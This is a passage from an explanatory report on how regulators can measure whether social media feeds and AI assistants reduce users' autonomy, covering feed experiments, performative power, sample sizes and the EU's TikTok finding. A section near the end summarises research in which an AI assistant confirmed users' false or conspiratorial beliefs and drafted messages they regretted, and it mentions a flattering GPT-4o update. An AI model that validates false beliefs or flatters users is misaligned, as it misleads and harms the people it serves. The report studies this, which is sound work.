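| Design | What investigators do | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment run by the platform | Have the company assign users at random to two versions, then compare what they do | The company controls the system, the measurements and the report |
| Re-ranking in the browser | Ask volunteers to install an extension that reorders the page before they see it | Volunteers may differ from other users, and the extension can work only with what it can reach |
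| Test accounts | Run scripted accounts that differ in one behaviour, then compare their feeds | The script's behaviour is a guess about people |
| Natural experiment | Find a point where chance or an abrupt cut-off decided what people saw | It may not have been chance |

#### Experiments run by the platform

A platform experiment is an A/B test that the authority helps to plan. The authority and the company first agree in writing on the change to test, the outcome to measure, the length of the trial and the groups they will examine separately. Before the trial starts, the company checks that its randomly assigned groups were behaving alike. At the end, analysts compare everyone in those randomly assigned groups, including people who stopped using the app.

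Only the company can easily test a ranking formula that leaves out watch time, because the test requires scoring every candidate video again for every request. The company can also include phone users and enrol a million people in an afternoon. But if it runs the trial alone, it may choose an outcome it expects to look good, or change the rest of the system halfway through, as Facebook did in 2020. Both are harder to do if the authority writes the plan and receives the logs for each group.

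#### Re-ranking without the platform's help

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, describes how to run them with an extension, a small program that a user adds to a web browser. The extension captures the feed as it arrives, identifies the posts that matter to the experiment, gives them new scores and displays the new order. It can also insert survey questions between posts.

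Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this method on search engines in *An engine not a camera*. Their browser extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and then showed the page. Over five months they collected about 57,000 searches from just over 80 people. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Combining a lower place with adverts or shopping boxes cut them by up to 66%. The group was small and may not search as others do, but each search was a separate random trial, so the average for these users is fairly precise.

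Studies that use browser extensions to alter feeds depend on browser makers and platforms allowing them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe Google's redesign of what extensions can do in Chrome, announced in 2019. Extensions could previously intercept and alter web traffic as it arrived, but now have to declare their filtering rules in advance. Google gave security and performance as its reasons, and Firefox kept the older arrangement. Gamba and colleagues focus mainly on advert blockers, but a researcher who reorders a feed needs similar permissions, and platforms may also try to block the research. An authority that relies on browser studies should check that they still work before planning a long one.

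#### Test accounts

To measure an effect with test accounts, investigators run pairs of accounts that behave identically except for one action, such as pressing "not interested". They need several pairs because even two accounts that behave identically may get slightly different feeds.

The accounts can't show what a person would have chosen from either feed. Investigators can programme an account to watch whatever comes first or to watch every betting clip, and the two rules may lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found little evidence of filter bubbles, feeds that narrow until people see mostly what they already agree with, including a YouTube study that used "counterfactual bots". The study is useful evidence about YouTube's software, but an authority would still want data on real users before drawing conclusions about their behaviour.

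#### Natural experiments

Sometimes the system produces something close to a random trial. Suppose it scores two cooking videos 0.8001 and 0.8000 for one user, and the reverse for another. These users differ in little except the order in which they see the videos, so if users in many such pairs tend to watch more of whichever video came first, position is probably the cause.

Zielnicki and colleagues used a related method, accounting for the data Netflix's system had about the user, the title and the moment, and treating the remaining variation in recommendations as if it were random. This assumption would fail if something they left out, such as a burst of press coverage, both led the system to recommend a series and made people want to watch it.

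They tested the approach against a randomised experiment that raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. Their model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a good check on how people move between titles, but weaker support for the 16%, 12% and 4% figures, because nobody ran those three versions of Netflix. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

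A natural experiment can also measure only the effects of differences in treatment that happened to occur. If no cut-off or accident ever took watch time out of the invented app's formula, the app's old data will not include a comparison of people's choices with and without watch time in the formula.

### What the feed experiments found

For a few years the best-known evidence on feeds came from experiments that Guess and other academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election and published in 2023. People given a date-ordered feed on Facebook or Instagram used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes didn't detectably change. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the ranking systems of 2020 and, on Facebook, a period of emergency measures. Two later experiments on X,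 both independent of the company, found that changes to the feed can alter attitudes.

#### Fewer hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published the first of these in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to change how often people on X saw posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A language model scored each political post on eight such attitudes, including support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and the extension reranked posts that showed at least four. The figures below are from their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

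The researchers recruited Americans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra hostile posts for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The researchers couldn't search all the posts on X, so they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds. Of 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished.

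The group shown fewer hostile posts saw about 91% fewer than its control group. Afterwards, its members rated people of the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. The group with extra hostile posts rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that these shifts match about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. That comparison makes two degrees sound like a lot, and the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. A chance result is less likely because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

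Feelings of anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but no such difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their use of X, so it's unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

#### Switching the ranked feed on and off

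Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In 2023 users could choose between "For you", the ranked feed, and "Following", which showed posts in date order from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active users through the polling company YouGov, assigned them at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them a small sum to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

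About a quarter of the participants already used the date-ordered feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranked feed on as well as off. Among these people, those switched to the ranked feed used X more than those who were not. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching people from the ranked feed to the date-ordered one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

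The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the date-ordered one, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. People who moved to the ranked feed also started following different accounts. At the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the date-ordered feed.

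### Why the results differ

The accounts people follow are probably part of the explanation. If a ranked feed introduces a man to an activist and he follows her, her posts will still appear when he switches to date order. Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the date-ordered feeds of both groups, including feeds people weren't using. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people's date-ordered feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

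The Facebook and X experiments both found that switching ranking off didn't change attitudes. The X result for switching off is based on 3,759 people, about three times as many as the result for switching on, so the lack of an effect isn't just due to a small sample. If an authority orders a company to offer a date-ordered feed and people's choices stay the same, the authority can't conclude that ranking never affected them.

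Another possible explanation is that the groups already differed. People who had chosen the date-ordered feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more than the others. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured, such as how much people like to be in control. Someone who has deliberately avoided the ranked feed may react to it more strongly than someone who has never thought about it.

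Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the opposing party in a week, while Gauthier and colleagues saw no change in seven weeks, and this difference is harder to explain. One reason may be the size of the change in what people saw. The extension removed nearly all of one hostile kind of post, while X's switch changed many things at once, including a large increase in entertainment. The participants also differed, since Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics. Their trial took place in an election summer, and they surveyed people the day after it ended, when any effect would have been fresh. Separating these explanations would take a new experiment that applied both changes to the same kind of people over the same period.

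Both experiments concern American politics, which is a small part of what a feed influences. Neither shows how much a feed changes what people buy, how long they sleep or whether they gamble, so an authority interested in those effects has to measure them.

### Performative power

The same comparison can be turned into a measure of how much a company is able to steer its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed one for competition authorities, which find it hard to assess market power when a service is free and the boundaries of its market are unclear. Their formula is:

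P = sup<sub>f ∈ F</sub> (1/|U|) × Σ<sub>u ∈ U</sub> E[dist(z(u), z<sub>f</sub>(u))]

U is the group of users, and z(u) is what user u does now, such as minutes of betting clips watched per week. F is the set of changes the company could make, and z<sub>f</sub>(u) is what user u would do if the company made change f. The function "dist" measures how far apart z(u) and z<sub>f</sub>(u) are, E averages over chance, and the sum divided by |U| averages over users. The "sup" takes the largest of these averages across the changes in F. Performative power is therefore the most that the company could alter its users' behaviour, on average, with those changes.

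The formula includes the size of each person's change but not its direction. Suppose a new ranking would make half the users of the invented app watch ten more minutes of betting clips a week and the other half ten fewer. The average would stay the same, so the company could report no effect, but that change alone would give the company a performative power of ten minutes.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so an experiment that compares averages usually gives only a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues calculate one from an earlier natural experiment on search adverts. Moving an advert from the second position to the first raised clicks per appearance by 0.0048, or about 21%, from about 0.0233. The search engine could make that change at any time, so its power over clicks is at least 0.0048. Extending the result from one user to all users assumes that what one person sees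 doesn't affect what another clicks. The search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also gives a minimum, because moving one result down a place is among the mildest changes a search engine can make.

#### Learning and steering

The measure also distinguishes between learning what users already like and steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict and sell. Both can improve a company's predictions. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with low performative power gains little by steering and may as well learn from past data. A company with high power can profit from steering, for example by rewarding creators who make predictable videos or by recommending addictive ones. In their simplified model of a market, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and two rivals offering perfect substitutes have none. Real apps lie somewhere between,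 since a user who leaves loses touch with friends there and loses her viewing history.

An authority has to choose the list of changes, F, carefully. If F included "show nothing but betting clips", almost any feed would look extremely powerful. A more useful list would contain changes the company has tested, launched or could plausibly launch. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can be used either to judge whether a platform could cause a particular change or to quantify the effect of something it has already done. For the invented app, the authority could measure the effect of the 3 March increase in the weight on finishing a clip, and separately estimate what a further increase would do.

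A high figure for performative power is a reason to investigate. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm, so showing that a measured change is bad for anyone's autonomy requires a separate argument. For example, a map app that can send thousands of drivers down a different road has a lot of performative power, but most of those drivers may welcome the change.

### How many people a study needs

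Suppose half the users of the invented app open it after midnight at least once a week, and the authority wants to know whether taking watch time out of the formula would cut that share to 48%. Even if the change did nothing, two random groups of users would differ a little by chance, so the study has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference of two percentage points from chance variation.

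A common rule for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the starting share and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the formula gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 10,000 people per group. A study of that size has 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of two percentage points about four times in five. The 16 comes from combining 80% power with the usual 5% standard for calling a result significant. To meet both, the real difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance gap). Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups vary, gives about 16. Detecting a one-point difference needs four times as many people, or 40,000 per group.

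The rule also helps in interpreting other people's results. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranked feed on, they compared groups of 626 and 580. A comparison between groups of about 600 can reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, and a somewhat smaller one on a lopsided question. The differences they reported on single questions were below eight points, which suggests that some reached significance partly by luck and that the true differences may be smaller. Their combined index of the questions about policy and current events is better evidence, because pooling answers and adjusting for people's earlier characteristics reduces the noise.

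Studies that measure the same people before and after a change can also work with fewer participants. If people's earlier answers account for three-quarters of the variation in their later ones, a study needs only about a quarter as many. This is one reason Piccardi and colleagues could aim for as few as 1,100.

#### When the concern is a small minority

If the authority is worried about the 1% of users whose feeds are mostly dieting videos, and wants to detect a fall from 50% to 48% among them, it still needs 10,000 of these users in each group. Recruiting at random, it would need a million people per group to find them. The total of two million is a fifth of the app's users, more than any university could recruit.

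Measuring only the average across all users is worse, because a two-point fall among 1% of users lowers that average by 0.02 points. By the same rule, detecting a change that small would take 100 million people per group, ten times as many users as the app has.

The problem becomes manageable if the authority can use individual records, because the company can then identify the roughly 100,000 people with a dieting feed before the trial starts and randomly assign 20,000 of them to the two versions. Without access to records that show who is in the minority, the authority can't run the study. A company that says its trials found no harm to vulnerable users may have included too few of them to detect any.

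The authority should choose these groups in advance. If analysts search through twenty groups that the change didn't affect, on average one will look significant at the 5% level by chance. A group that turns up in such a search is worth testing again with new people.

### What a short trial can miss

The X study ran for seven weeks, which is long for an experiment but short compared with the years many people spend on a feed. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while party loyalty may take much longer than several weeks to change. Other outcomes, such as a teenager's idea of a normal body, could also take that long.

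A short trial can also exaggerate an effect. People may explore a new feed for a few days and then return to old habits. Similarly, the anger and sadness in Piccardi and colleagues' study seem to have faded. The authority can ask for weekly results, because an effect that shrinks from twelve minutes in the first week to three in the eighth calls for a different judgement from one that grows. If the company has kept a group of users on an older version for a long time, that group gives even better evidence.

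Creators also adapt to the ranking formula. If the invented app removes watch time from the formula for 1% of users, creators will keep designing videos to hold attention, because the other 99% still get the old ranking. If the company made the change for everybody, some creators would probably start making different videos, and users' choices would change again. A small trial can't show this second effect. Launching the change in one country and comparing it with similar countries might, but the comparison would be less reliable the more those countries differed.

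#### Effects that spread between users

Random assignment gives an accurate estimate only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's behaviour, and on a social app it often does. If one group gets fewer betting clips, their friends in the other group still send them some, so the trial understates the effect of the change. On a shop or hotel site, the trial can overstate the effect. If a new ranking sends one group to the cheapest rooms and those rooms sell out, the other group books fewer of them, and the gap between the groups is larger than the change that would occur if everybody had the new ranking.

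One remedy is to assign whole towns or groups of friends together, so that most of a user's contacts get the same version. The study then needs many more participants, because users in the same town resemble each other and each adds less information than a user assigned individually. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each town has 1,000 users and 1% of the variation in behaviour lies between towns. The study would need about eleven times as many people, so the 10,000 per group becomes 110,000, spread over 110 towns in each group. A platform can run a study of that size more easily than outside researchers can.

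#### People who leave

Some people drop out of every study, and if they leave for reasons connected with the change being tested, the groups are no longer comparable. For example, if 100 users watch an average of 50 minutes a day and a new formula drives away ten who watched five minutes each, the average among the remaining users rises to 55 minutes even though none of them changed their habits. In its own trial, a company can correct for this by counting the people who left as watching for zero minutes, which gives an average of 49.5 and shows that total viewing fell.

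Survey answers are harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the people who dropped out would have said. About a quarter of the participants who qualified for the re-ranking study didn't finish it, though Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups. In the X study, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could stay on their existing feed. Some of those who had to switch may have quit because they disliked the new feed.

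Gauthier and colleagues checked for this kind of bias with a method called Lee bounds, which calculates how much the missing people could matter. With those two dropout rates, an analyst would remove about 2.3% of the group that kept more of its members, taking out the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest scorers in another. The two results give a range for the effect, provided that the change only pushes people out of the study and doesn't persuade others to stay. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that dropout didn't meaningfully affect their findings.

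## Judging whether the changes show a loss of autonomy

Suppose a well-run trial shows that the invented app's formula makes people watch three more betting clips a week than they would if watch time didn't count. The authority now knows roughly how much the formula changes what people watch. It must still decide whether the change reduced anyone's autonomy, because influence doesn't always do so, as when a good teacher changes what pupils read. Nobody can measure a loss of autonomy directly, so researchers use indicators, each of which is better evidence on some of the four standards (options, manipulation, reflection and information) than on others.

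### What people watch and what they say they want

Under the reflection standard, a feed is cause for concern if it keeps serving things that people watch but say they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this on Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 American users, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

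Overall, people wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the date-ordered ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). But they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were also much angrier. In Twitter's own tests, the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so on politics it seems to have held their attention with tweets they would rather not have seen. These results support the claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want on politics, but not across the feed as a whole.

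Both differences are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The date-ordered feed is also an imperfect comparison, because a ranked feed influences whom people follow.

Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what people want. From the twenty or so tweets each person saw, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the person had rated highest. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The engagement formula had picked half of the tweets in this small pool, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets made the list much less hostile without making it more one-sided, but the researchers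 chose that rule, not the users.

People sometimes say they want documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them. An authority can check whether the gap between survey answers and viewing records changes when the company changes the design, without deciding which of the two shows the real person. If a new formula makes people watch more betting clips while fewer of them say they want such clips, the formula has widened the gap.

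### Staying longer than intended

Investigators can ask users how long they would like to spend on an app and how long they expect to spend, then compare both answers with the log. Suppose a woman would like to spend 40 minutes a day on the invented app, expects to spend 55 and spends 62 (all figures about the app are invented). She expects 15 of the extra minutes but would rather not spend them, which is a matter for the reflection standard. She doesn't expect the other seven, which fits the information standard better, and telling her about them might be enough to fix the problem.

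People also eat more biscuits than they would like, so an overrun alone proves little about the app. It becomes evidence about the design when it differs between randomly assigned groups. Suppose that in the trial where a new formula raised average use from 50 to 62 minutes, both groups said they would like to spend 45. The formula then increased the average overrun from 5 minutes to 17. If the group with the new formula had said 57 instead, the overrun would be 5 minutes in both groups, and the extra time would look more like enjoyment. People may understate how long they want to spend on something they feel guilty about, but this should affect both groups about equally and so largely cancel out.

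According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission argued in February that features which keep "rewarding" users with new content put the brain into "autopilot mode", and that research shows this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. If this is why people overrun, the manipulation standard applies, because they aren't really deciding to go on. Counting minutes can't show whether they are deciding. A trial could interrupt one group after every twenty videos to ask whether they want to continue, and pause another group for the same length of time without asking, since some people will leave just because the pause annoys them. If many more people stop when asked, part of their viewing was probably not a decision.

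### How hard it is to change the feed

*Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposes measuring the effort a user has to make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed. The paper calls this effort the "barrier to exit" and illustrates it with public data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site.

For each period, they add up a user's ratings of films with a certain tag, such as "violence", giving more weight to films that the tag fits better. They then set an upper and a lower limit, two standard deviations above and below the recent average, and average these limits across all the tags. The barrier is the sum of the user's totals from the time they go above the upper limit to the time they fall below the lower one:

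BtE = Σ c<sub>τ</sub>, for τ from t<sub>x</sub> to t<sub>y</sub>

Here c<sub>τ</sub> is the user's total for the tag in period τ, t<sub>x</sub> is the period when that total goes above the upper limit, and t<sub>y</sub> is the period when it falls below the lower limit. If a user's totals for violent films are 9, 7, 6 and 2, and only the 9 and the 2 are outside the limits, the barrier is 24. If the total had dropped straight from 9 to 2, the barrier would be 11.

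The idea behind the measure is more useful than its formula. MovieLens doesn't publish the lists of films it recommended, so the totals include only the user's actions. Someone who slowly tires of violent films gets a high barrier even if the site would have stopped recommending such films at the first sign of boredom. Rakova and Chowdhury plot the measure for a single user and say that it can't easily be generalised across users.

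An authority that can have the company rerun a feed can measure the effort directly. Take the woman whose feed on the invented app is full of dieting videos. Inspectors rerun her feed twice, once as it was and once with a press of "not interested" added. Dieting videos make up 40% of the feed without the press and 38% with it, which is a relative cut of 5%. If every further press cuts the remaining share by another 5%, the share after n presses is:

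40% × 0.95<sup>n</sup>

After 27 presses it is 10.01%, so she needs 28 presses to bring it below 10%.

That assumes each press works as well as the one before. If each press instead cut the share by two percentage points, she would need 16. Inspectors should therefore also run the test with five, ten and twenty presses, and measure how long the effect lasts. If each press wore off after 14 days and she pressed once a day, the share would settle at about 19.5% and never reach 10%.

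She would probably give up long before that, because she couldn't see the button working. In a feed of 100 videos a day, one press would cut the expected number of dieting videos from 40 to 38, but chance alone can easily move the daily number by five either way. She would reasonably conclude that the button does nothing, although the company could prove that it works by averaging over millions of presses. Under the options standard, a control that takes 28 presses is hardly a realistic way out. Under the reflection standard, the feed still goes against a wish she has stated clearly.

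Measuring how she got into this position also helps. If finishing five dieting videos raised their share from 3% to 40%, the app gives more weight to five videos she watched out of curiosity than to two dozen refusals.

Inspectors can also use reruns to find out which videos a person could reach by behaving differently. They change the likes, skips and watch times in a copy of her record in many ways and see what appears. Suppose the app sorts its videos into 50 topics, and nothing she could do in a week would bring more than 20 of them into her feed. She could find the other 30 only by searching, which matters under the options standard. A topic she could reach in theory may still not be a realistic option, for example if she would have to like 200 opera clips before seeing a second opera singer. Making everything easy to reach is not always better, though. If a single pause can change what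 the feed shows, she can get away from a topic easily, but she can also start getting videos she never meant to ask for, which may be how she ended up with the dieting videos.

### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

A company may reply with a survey in which most users say they feel in control of their feed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, describe an experiment that shows why such a survey can mislead. They planned to assign 500 people at random to one of five versions of a news site:

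- no explanation and no control
- a notice about the use of personal data
- the notice and a choice to accept or decline
- the notice and a setting for how much of the news the AI recommends
- the notice and both controls

Participants would then say how much they felt they could influence the system.

All five versions end with the same 12 headlines. People who refuse to share their data see them too, with a note saying the selection is random. The researchers ask participants about their politics beforehand so that the headlines seem personal. This is a sensible design for studying how the process feels, because the headlines can't cause any difference between the groups. But the controls therefore have no effect on what anyone sees. If people with more controls reported feeling more in control, they would be describing an influence they didn't have.

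A real app could do the same thing by accident if its engineers added a slider but never connected it to the ranking. The opposite mistake is also possible. If an app filters out a muted topic so well that the user forgets she muted it, she might tell a survey that she has no say over her feed.

Surveys about control are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If people say a button works and the logs show it doesn't, the mismatch is evidence under the information standard, because they are relying on something false. If people say a working button does nothing, the company may only need to explain it better.

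### TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding on TikTok's "For You" feed that raises many of these issues. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, says that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image. It calls the result a "rabbit hole". The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices to see less of something, that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, and that TikTok's measures to vary the recommendations don't sufficiently reduce repetition.

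TikTok rejected this. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes the company telling Reuters that the Commission's claims were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". That doesn't answer the point about weight, because a button that is easy to find and use could still cut a topic only from 40% of the feed to 38%. TikTok can give the Commission a more detailed reply than it gives reporters, and its best reply would be to show how much the feed changes after people press the button.

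The finding fits the reflection standard best. A user who asks to see less of something has said what she wants, but the Commission says that the formula gives more weight to how long she watches. TikTok could fairly answer that one press of the button is ambiguous, because she may have disliked that video or its creator and not the topic. Pressing it on ten videos about weight loss is a much clearer signal, so an authority should look at repeated presses first.

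Under the options standard, the evidence is mixed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the feed leads people into "rabbit holes they cannot easily escape from". But users can switch to a feed without personalisation, although very few do. The test accounts in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* also saw far fewer mental-health videos when they avoided them, but this way out is hard for someone who finds the videos difficult to ignore.

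Meeting the manipulation standard takes more evidence, because a system that gives people more of what they watch doesn't necessarily bypass their judgement. It might exploit a weakness if it treats an unhappy person's lingering over sad videos as a sign that she wants more of them. Investigators could test this by asking the same people about those videos when they feel better and checking whether the feed still fits their answers.

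The label on the button matters under the information standard because most people would take "not interested" to mean that the app will show them less of that kind of content. If watch time usually overrides the button, the label misleads them, and a plain explanation of what the button does would at least correct that.

The Commission could win its case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act without showing that anyone lost autonomy, because the case is that TikTok didn't properly assess or reduce risks to users' wellbeing. An official, asked how rabbit holes might contribute to radicalisation, said that the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian report of a Politico story. An authority that wants to rely on autonomy instead may need evidence beyond the Commission's.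 The Commission's findings were still preliminary in early December.

### Assistants and disempowerment

Unlike feeds, which record what people watched, conversations with an AI assistant often record what people believe, want and regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million such conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when the paper came out.

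Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic or their actions don't fit their values. In the example that accompanies it, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, press her to rank economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. False beliefs fall mainly under the information standard, while inauthentic judgments and actions that don't fit a person's values are close to the reflection standard. The definition leaves out the options standard because it concerns how people deal with the situation they are in, so even a prisoner can count as empowered.

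In the study, a change in behaviour doesn't count as disempowering in itself. Neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available, or deferring to someone else's judgment. The traveller who tells an assistant to book any decent hotel would therefore not count as disempowered unless the booking went against what she cares about.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as an assistant confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The researchers point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations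 a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, people had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they caution that people may not notice such a change for years.

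The researchers consider these rates a likely minimum, because they could detect harm only if people revealed it in the same conversation. However, wrongly rating ordinary conversations as severe pushes the rates up. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe (a hypothetical rate), about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is reassuring for broad patterns but a loose check on a rare category. The model also made some plain mistakes, such as flagging people who ordered the assistant to call them "Master" as if they had submitted to it.

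The study also can't show what Claude caused. Someone who sends a break-up message written by an assistant might otherwise have sent one written by a friend and regretted that. Testing for causation would take a trial that randomly gave some users a version that asks what they want to say before it drafts anything. A month later, the trial would have to ask all users whether they stood by what they had sent. The data come from one company's product and were rated by that company's models. Officials can't assume other assistants have similar rates, but they can ask other companies to run the same analysis.

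The most useful result for an authority may be that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, in a separate set of rated conversations. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had also pleased its users. The researchers acknowledge that the people who rated the conversations may have been content to defer to the assistant. Either way, a company can't use high approval to show that its assistant respects people's autonomy.

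The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have come to trust AI more.

### When the indicators mislead or disagree

Several of these indicators work worst when the influence has been most successful. If a year of dieting videos persuades a woman that she wants them, she will say so in a survey, and the gap between what she watches and what she says she wants will disappear. Similarly, in the study of Claude, most of the people who had adopted false beliefs after the assistant confirmed them said they still believed them and expressed no regret. To catch such cases, investigators have to ask people early on, preferably when they join, what they want, and then follow how their answers change. A changed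 answer still doesn't prove harm, as the bookbinder's case showed.

Indicators can also point in different directions. Suppose the authority compares three versions of the invented app:

| Indicator | Current feed | Feed ranked by survey answers | Current feed, with "not interested" as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos that users say they want more of | 55% | 68% | 57% |
| Minutes a day beyond what users would like | 17 | 6 | 16 |
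| Presses needed to bring a topic below 10% | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| Topics a typical user could reach, out of 50 | 30 | 18 | 28 |

The feed ranked by survey answers does best on the two indicators tied to the reflection standard, but it lets users reach the fewest topics. Something similar happened on Twitter, where ranking by stated preference removed much of the political content from the other side. Turning the button into a filter solves the problem of the 28 presses but does almost nothing about overruns, probably because people who stay too long on the app aren't pressing buttons. If the authority had measured only the button, the company could have fixed it and declared the matter closed.

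It is clearer to judge the standards in the four rows separately than to combine them into a single score, because whoever chose the weights would determine the result. The authority should have at least two kinds of evidence before it finds a failure, such as logs showing that a button barely works and interviews with people who tried to use it. If they disagree, the authority has a reason to look further before it accuses anyone.

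### Who should set the threshold

Someone has to decide how many presses are too many, and a statistical test can't do this. With 10 million users, almost any difference is statistically significant, including a drop from 40% to 38% that no user would notice. Researchers can report that one press removes a twentieth of the dieting videos, but whether that is enough depends on how much weight society gives to people's stated wishes and on what would have to be given up to respect them more.

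The company shouldn't set the threshold alone, since it would be tempted to put it just below its own results. Users can set some of the limits. Rakova and Chowdhury suggest that a system could show people their own barriers to exit and let them adjust the limits. This makes sense for questions such as how much of a feed should be about dieting, because people differ and each knows best for herself. But users can't set the minimum strength of a control, because they would need a working control to set it.

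That minimum is a public decision. Legislators can set the principle that a control must do what its label says, and the regulator can turn it into numbers after hearing from companies, users and researchers. The regulator should publish the numbers before it sees any app's results. For example, it could require that one press of a button reduces a topic by at least half for 30 days, for at least nine in ten people who press it. Nobody can prove that half is the right figure, and 40% might be just as reasonable, but the invented app's button would fail under either figure because it cuts the topic by 5%.

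The threshold could be stricter for children and for topics where a mistake does more damage, such as self-harm or gambling. It should be less strict where a strong control would often remove too much. For example, one press on a bad recipe shouldn't remove all cooking from someone's feed for a month.

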